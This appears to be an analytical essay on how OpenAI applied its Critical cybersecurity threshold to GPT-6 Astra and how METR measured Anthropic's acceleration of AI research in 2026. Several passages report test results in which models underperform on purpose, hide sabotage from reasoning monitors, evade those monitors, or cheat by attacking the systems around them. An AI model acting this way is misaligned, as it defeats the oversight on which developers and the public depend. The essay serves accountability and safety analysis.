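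Two products are weak evidence for "many" systems, and the outside results were mixed. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's results may differ from OpenAI's partly because OpenAI let Astra search the web and divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet.

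OpenAI gave more weight to its own trials than to Irregular's less alarming results, which a company that wanted to keep Astra below the threshold could have used to build a respectable case. This is the strongest sign that motivated reasoning did not determine OpenAI's conclusion about what Astra could do.

OpenAI had no preset score that would have forced this conclusion. The system card includes a passing mark for OpenAI's new test of a Critical biological ability. That mark is based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra did not reach it. The card's discussion of cybersecurity includes no such mark. OpenAI relied on judgment, so another team with the same results might have rated Astra only High.

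The timing also made the final declaration easier. When OpenAI admitted its doubts on 7 August, it did not yet have the safeguards it wanted and had to pause some of its work. By 1 September, it could announce in the same post that the model met the Critical threshold and that OpenAI was ready to release it.

### What "halt further development" required

The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" when a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

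OpenAI paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements and continued the work that met them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". But the framework requires more than a slowdown for a model that has reached Critical.

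In its defense, OpenAI could point out that it had not yet decided in August that Astra was Critical. For a model that it only expects to reach that level, the framework requires extra safeguards during development but doesn't explicitly require a halt. This reading fits the text, but it means that a company may never have to halt if it finishes its safeguards while a model's status is still in doubt. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical four days later, so its new requirements were already in place when the stricter rule for Critical models clearly applied.

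OpenAI could also argue that the halt lasts only until it has *specified* a standard for safeguards, which a company could do in an afternoon. The framework does not require it to wait until the safeguards work or until anyone else has approved them. Another part of the framework does require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

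Either argument might persuade a careful lawyer, but the public could reasonably have expected a real stop. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz had taken Critical to mean that a company should stop training the model and ideally go back to an earlier version, or even delete the model if necessary.

### A standard written after the model existed

OpenAI declared Astra Critical before it had published a standard for Critical models. The 2025 framework has an appendix of possible safeguards and required security practices, but these are for models at High. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It had not done so by the time of the declaration, and *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

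A critique from when that version came out, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already identified this weakness. It called the new text clearly better than the old one, but complained that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. For that reason, it said, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

In its September post, OpenAI said that safeguards for a Critical model must prevent people from using Astra to attack well-defended systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. These are sensible goals, but OpenAI did not say how often a safeguard could fail and still be good enough.

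OpenAI had already listed many of the individual measures in 2025 as possible safeguards for models at High, including isolated test environments, limits on internet access and AI monitors. In August 2026 it made such measures compulsory for Astra and applied them much more widely. It also encrypted saved copies of the model and required tests of Astra's behavior before giving employees broad access. This was a real improvement, but outsiders still can't tell from the published documents where the High standard ends and the Critical one begins.

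The order matters because a company that writes the standard last already knows what it can deliver. Suppose a company thinks ten protections are worth having but can finish only seven by its planned launch. If it had written the standard a year earlier, it might have required nine and had to delay the launch. If it writes the standard in the month before launch, it will be tempted to decide that only those seven are necessary. Nobody has shown that OpenAI reasoned this way, but whether it did would matter much less if it had fixed its response in advance.

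OpenAI has a good answer to part of this criticism. Before the summer, it mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. A detailed standard written in 2025 might have had the same gap. But the company could have set a minimum and raised it as it learned more. For example, it could have promised to monitor every use of a Critical model with tools and to let an outside body examine the safeguards before release.

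### OpenAI judges its own safeguards

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went first to a limited set of organisations and would reach software developers and paying ChatGPT subscribers within days. Only vetted users would get the most advanced hacking abilities, starting with a small group of testers.

With these restrictions, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks in which the company asked it to write code proving that attackers could exploit a flaw, compared with 92% for the version for vetted defenders. Without the separate systems that scan for misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

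Four private firms tried to get around the full set of safeguards, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. But OpenAI's automated searches found new methods that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added protections against them. These tests are useful evidence, but OpenAI hadn't published beforehand what result would make it postpone the launch.

The evidence about the model acting on its own is harder to interpret. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and left them a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training and to add that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

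Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there. When told to do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors detecting it, and it could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which Astra was instructed to evade the monitors, and that the model broke fewer safety rules overall. But monitoring was supposed to catch the model when it did misbehave, so the finding weakens one of the main safeguards the release depended on.

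Even when the monitors detect something, people need time to react. When this happens inside OpenAI, the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alarms, staff are expected to stop the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A harmful action could therefore continue for about an hour. The system for customers can stop many tasks automatically, but OpenAI warns that harm may occur before the system stops them.

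Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also tested Astra's behavior, and OpenAI included their evaluations in the system card. Outsiders had a larger part in this case than in most earlier threshold decisions, but none had the power to stop the release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed a confidential report on the safeguards and made a recommendation. The company's leaders, who appoint the group's members for one-year terms, decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

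The Financial Times had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The disagreement is hard for outsiders to settle, because a company can reassign a team's people and duties while keeping its name. The extensive tests of Astra show that somebody was still doing the work in August. But the framework lets OpenAI's leaders decide how many people and how much money the work gets, so they could have broken up the team just before the framework's hardest test without violating it.

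### How much the threshold achieved

The threshold worked in several of the ways its supporters had hoped. OpenAI had described a dangerous ability more than a year earlier, looked for it, and told the public as soon as it could no longer rule it out. It acted without waiting for proof and accepted delays. Without a published definition, the company could have described Astra simply as its best model yet for cybersecurity, and nobody would have had a text to cite against that description.

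The incident at Hugging Face makes it hard to tell how much of OpenAI's caution came from the threshold. OpenAI was already tightening its security and might have restricted Astra's hacking abilities anyway. The threshold's clearest effects are the announcement on 7 August, the pause in noncompliant work on Astra and the wider monitoring of the model. These measures are useful, but they fall well short of the halt that OpenAI seemed to promise in its framework.

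The threshold was much weaker as a check on the decision to release. After seeing the model, OpenAI chose its response, carried out part of a halt, and judged for itself whether that response was good enough. Outsiders can verify that the company used its old definition of Critical, but not that its safeguards were sufficient, because OpenAI had not written a standard for that beforehand and has published only a summary of the report they would need.

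This is almost the reverse of Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.6. Anthropic knew what it would have to do if the model had crossed the threshold, but struggled to decide whether it had. OpenAI reached a clear verdict on Astra's ability without having settled what would follow from it. That may have made the verdict easier to reach, since OpenAI knew that calling Astra Critical would not keep it off the market for long.

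### The promised rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" its framework to cover safeguards during training and release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both called this a rewrite.

OpenAI judged Astra under the old text of its framework, which makes it less suspicious that it announced changes to the rule while applying it for the first time. The suspicion would have been hard to answer if OpenAI had published a looser framework before 1 September and judged Astra under that. The better complaint is that the update was late, since OpenAI had said in 2025 that an update should come before any model reached Critical.

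No new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but it wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to release. The overview covers much of the same ground as the promised revision, but it only describes OpenAI's practices, so the company could change them without breaking a promise.

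OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the day before that overview, still uses the old High and Critical levels. OpenAI rated both of its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical for cybersecurity. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, making it the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting this "rather than dodging", but did not expect its extra monitoring and behavior tests to be enough in the cases where they would matter most. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than the first Astra at evading the monitors.

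The rule about halting development also applies at the Critical thresholds for self-improvement and for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI has begun to prepare for the weapons threshold. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts, and is drawing up a list of possible safeguards for a model that reaches Critical. If it publishes a standard before it has such a model, outsiders will be able to compare its response with that standard, which they could not do for Astra.

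## August to November 2026: outsiders measure Anthropic's acceleration threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a document for investors that it had met its threshold for AI research. The threshold concerns how fast the company improves its models with the models' own help. A developer whose models speed up its research could reach every other danger sooner than anyone had planned for. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that it was still below the threshold. Between the two statements, METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data.

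### Two years of progress in one

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described the threshold as AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic amended the definition twice between April and July. Under version 3.4, it meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing more of the research.

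Dramatic acceleration means doubling the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a rate twice what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

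Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. In a normal year, a developer might use three times as much computing power and make its algorithms three times as efficient, so its effective compute would grow 3 × 3 = 9 times. Fitting two such years into one would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. A developer progressing at *a* times the normal rate would multiply it by 9^a:

- at 2 times the normal rate, 9^2 = 81
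- at 1.97 times, 9^1.97 ≈ 76
- at 1.4 times, 9^1.4 ≈ 22.

A company progressing at 1.97 times the normal rate would make two years' progress in a year and less than six days. At 1.4 times, it would need about a year and five months.

The 2024 policy set the threshold at about a 1,000-fold increase a year, rounded down from 1,225. The rounding lowered the threshold from 2 times the normal rate to about 1.94, so a company at 1.97 times the normal rate would have been above the rounded threshold but below the exact one. In version 3.4, the figure of 9 is only an illustration, and Anthropic must work out the normal rate when it applies the rule.

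### What the wording leaves open

To find the normal rate, Anthropic has to decide when AI's help with research became significant. Suppose a capability index rises by 10 points in one year, 15 in the next and 24 in the year after that. If AI's help was already significant in the second year, the normal rate is 10 points a year and the company is now moving 2.4 times as fast, which is above the threshold. If the help became significant only in the third year, the normal rate is the fastest earlier one, 15 points a year, and the company is moving 1.6 times as fast, which is below the threshold.

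The policy doesn't name an index either. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine scores from many benchmarks into one number. The result depends on which benchmarks and models go into it, and benchmarks that models have nearly mastered are poor measures of further progress.

Even if people agree on the rate, they can disagree about how much of a doubling AI must cause before its share is "substantial". The word "expect" makes the threshold partly a forecast, so Anthropic can act before the danger arrives, but outsiders have nothing to measure yet. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

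### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to Constantin. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It rated the risk from automated research as low, though ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company was less confident in this rating because models had saturated the best tests.

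In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful for the 186 pages because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. He gave this praise on the assumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

The private version of the report, which METR read, was less reassuring about acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for one leading indicator. It thought describing the speed-up as about two would have been more informative than describing it as below two.

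Anthropic's public statement that the figure was less than 2 was true of its central estimate. But an outside reader might have guessed 1.5, and could not have learned from the published report that the company thought it could plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

METR published its conclusions on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its "early warning threshold" by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not.

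Until February, Anthropic's policy treated a threshold as crossed if the company could not show that a model was below it. Under that rule, a judgment of "plausible" in July would probably have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed, whichever way the researchers leaned. Version 3.4 instead requires Anthropic to decide whether it believes the threshold has been crossed, so the company can report that it is below the threshold even if it leans only slightly toward "no".

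### Eleven weeks inside the company

In its review of the February risk report, METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of sixteen employees. METR had much better evidence when it reviewed the August report, and alongside that review it published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models, and Brinsa notes that they had not asked to.

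Scores for unreleased models matter because a company can use a model in its research long before outsiders hear of it, and may never release it. An outsider who plots only public releases will see progress late and may miss some of it. METR therefore dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data and remove non-public information from the published study. Midway through, Anthropic was also able to drop a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion by then, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But the split would have helped readers judge whether the company's safety work was keeping pace with its work on capabilities.

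*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not pay METR, a nonprofit funded by donations. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. These conflicts are fairly ordinary, and METR disclosed them. The dependence on access is the most serious, because an evaluator cannot remove it by assigning a different reviewer.

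### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a tester can define clearly and grade. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is the growth of scores on Anthropic's index. The table converts several estimates into yearly growth, using the policy's example of ninefold growth in a normal year.

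| Estimate | Multiple of the normal rate | Growth in effective compute in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | 2 | 81× |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August figures | 1.97 | 76× |
| METR's main estimate from index scores | 1.9 | 65× |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 | 27× to 470× |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11× to 585× |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 | 22× |

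The last column assumes that index scores rise by the same amount each time effective compute grows by a given factor. If they don't, the conversion is invalid, but the multiples are unaffected.

The confidence interval runs from well below the threshold to well above it, and it leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Honest analysts could therefore have disagreed about whether Anthropic had barely accelerated or was far past the threshold.

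The estimate of 1.4 comes from a version of the analysis that includes every developer's models. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Which explanation is right matters more than the exact width of the interval, because the first supports the lower estimate and the second supports the higher one.

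In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user had Claude replot METR's published scores with different groups of models. One version showed a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The user worried that the original graph framed the case too strongly, but accepted that METR had ruled out a jump with no acceleration after it.

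The estimates had also been rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier, and that a later system card gave about 1.7. With recent unreleased models, the estimate reached 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks someone who knew only about the public models could still have argued for a single jump, but that the internal models make this hard to believe.

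METR had further evidence that it considered more informative than the index, but readers cannot check it. If that evidence is as strong as METR implies, the wide range in the table makes the case look weaker than it is.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role at first, in late 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

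Anthropic notes in its policy that the threshold is much harder to reach than a doubling of researchers' productivity. In its example, computing power still triples each year, so effective compute can grow 81-fold in a year only if algorithms improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3). At the usual threefold improvement a year, that much progress on algorithms would take three years (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the reasoning further. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, without having worked on the study or seen the unredacted version. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

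progress on algorithms ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments).

To make algorithms improve three times as fast with the same computing power, AI would have to make research labour 3² = 9 times as productive. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times, or about 10 once easy discoveries start to run out.

This is close to what Anthropic's employees reported. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But they voted by choosing an emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its earlier review, METR had already doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more of them.

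The blogger nostalgebraist challenged METR's attribution in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running discussion thread. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length before answering. Nobody attributed that speedup to AIs doing research, because the AI agents of the time were too weak. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because the same training method reached Anthropic later.

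This fits METR's view, and Anthropic's, that other factors mattered most at the start. The disagreement is about why the faster pace has lasted. OpenAI's progress stayed at its new rate after 2024 without much help from AI, so a lasting increase at Anthropic doesn't prove that AI is causing it. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should level off at about twice the old one, but it should keep rising if AI is increasingly driving the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

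METR's central figures also leave the threshold itself in doubt. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI has then sped up current progress by a factor of only

2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also estimate about 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at double both the fastest earlier rate of progress and the rate the company would expect without AI. On METR's figures, Anthropic just meets the first condition but not the second. To meet both, it would have to progress at about 2.4 times its old rate, which would still not surprise METR.

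Cotra read the same study and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra's summary of the rule includes only the comparison with the fastest earlier rate. Two careful readers can therefore accept all of METR's numbers and still disagree about whether Anthropic crossed the threshold, because one applies a comparison that the other omits.

### Evidence that readers could not see

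METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The missing items include estimates of progress on algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models.

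These are nearly the same matters that the policy leaves to judgment. Readers can examine the index and argue about the baseline, as several did within days, but they cannot check why METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI or whether Anthropic's forecasts support a doubling. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that could show other labs how to go faster. If the danger is that AI research speeds up everywhere, publishing those details could make it worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals,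 and an outsider can't tell how many of them safety alone would have justified.

In its November study, METR saw far more than it had for a lighter review published two weeks earlier, but it could disclose a smaller share of what it saw. The earlier paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered another part of the August report and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

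Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but considered them acceptable in exchange for getting the study at all. This seems right for a first attempt. Without METR, the public would still have had only "less than a factor of 2", and would not have known how close Anthropic thought it was. The arrangement is less satisfactory as a permanent check, because the public has to trust an evaluator that the company lets in instead of the company itself.

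Anthropic could let outsiders check its forecasts later without revealing its methods now. For example, it could give METR a sealed prediction of what its index score will be in a year, and METR could publish the prediction when the year is up. Rivals would learn little from a year-old prediction, and readers would see how well the company can predict its own progress.

### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

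Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while METR worked, and it changed the description of the threshold in its prospectus twice in two weeks. Zinner compared the three versions.

In the original, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November the company added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it disclosed that it had decided it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

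A day before the final version, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The two documents are compatible because the system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the determination covers the trend and the models Anthropic expects to build next.

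It makes sense to let forecasts count because benchmark scores measure models that researchers have already built, so they show an acceleration only after the work behind it is done. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence came from such "lagging indicators". A company that waited for proof might confirm the doubling a model generation too late. OpenAI's requirement that a speed-up last several months had the same problem.

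A forecast is also very hard to challenge. Anthropic did not identify the future models, or say when it expects them or how much acceleration they will bring. A different management could forecast a slowdown from the same trend and declare the threshold unmet, and outsiders would be no better able to contradict it. Here the company used its discretion to reach the more alarming conclusion, which counts against the suspicion that it stretched the rule in its own favor.

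The public record does not show whether METR's work, newer internal data or legal liability did most to prompt Anthropic's admission. METR finished its work on 29 October and published on 5 November, between the second and third versions of the prospectus, and Anthropic had seen METR's text in order to redact it. The company also had newer data of its own. American law makes a company liable to investors for leaving important facts out of a prospectus, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to disclose a threshold it believed it had met. Nobody else to whom it had described the threshold had a comparable claim on it.

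Anthropic also made the disclosure in an unusual place. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its safety policy page, so someone following the policy through Anthropic's safety pages would have missed the most serious finding the company had made under it.

### What follows from the determination

Under the policy that applied until February, a finding of dramatic acceleration would have required security strong enough to stop attacks by a state. Anthropic has since replaced its binding safeguards with its own plans, so meeting the threshold now mainly commits it to carrying out those plans for security research, record-keeping, testing and reporting. It set no deadline for having all of this in place, and it had begun much of the work before the determination.

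The records of development work are most directly relevant to this threshold. Anthropic warned investors that as AI does more of its research, the company "may lose visibility" into processes that people can no longer easily understand or control. It plans to use AI to search the records for security threats and for suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems.

External review is the strongest duty attached to the threshold, but Anthropic's reason for concluding that it met the threshold may have postponed that review. The duty applies only to a heavily redacted risk report that covers a model Anthropic believes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its conclusion on models that do not yet exist, and it has declined to say that its newest released model crosses the threshold. On a literal reading, the company has met the threshold but has no model that triggers the review.

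A similar gap affects the 30-day rule for internal models. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those in its published analyses, it has 30 days to publish a new analysis. An expectation about the next model does not trigger the deadline. Anthropic could close both gaps by treating the determination as if it applied to its best current model, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in any case. The next full risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

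Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead does cover models that it "will imminently develop", but the promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Such evidence would be hard to find, because OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement eight days after the determination. Anthropic could therefore meet its most serious threshold and continue development.

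In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models. Its plans for this threshold did not require the pause, and its own staff can still use the models to speed up research.

### A warning that the company acts against

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, although "it's hard to say exactly how much". In September, while METR was still collecting its data, Dario Amodei had called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Anthropic holds that the acceleration is real and worrying, and that everyone needs to slow down together.

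A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety on 18 November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and objected that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. Anthropic can point out that its determination disclosed a danger before it had proof. The signers can reply that Anthropic told investors that self-improving AI was approaching in a document meant to raise money for developing it further.

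Forecasters outside the company took the finding seriously. Lifland and colleagues, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI research accelerating until machines surpass people, calculated from METR's figures that real progress was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Cotra called the study the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because the companies' own statements had led him to expect roughly this result. He wanted Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the unredacted study.

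People with subpoena power could obtain the forecasts and the evidence about AI's share of the speed-up without relying on the company's goodwill. They would still have to decide what the policy means by "double" and what should happen once a developer reaches that threshold.
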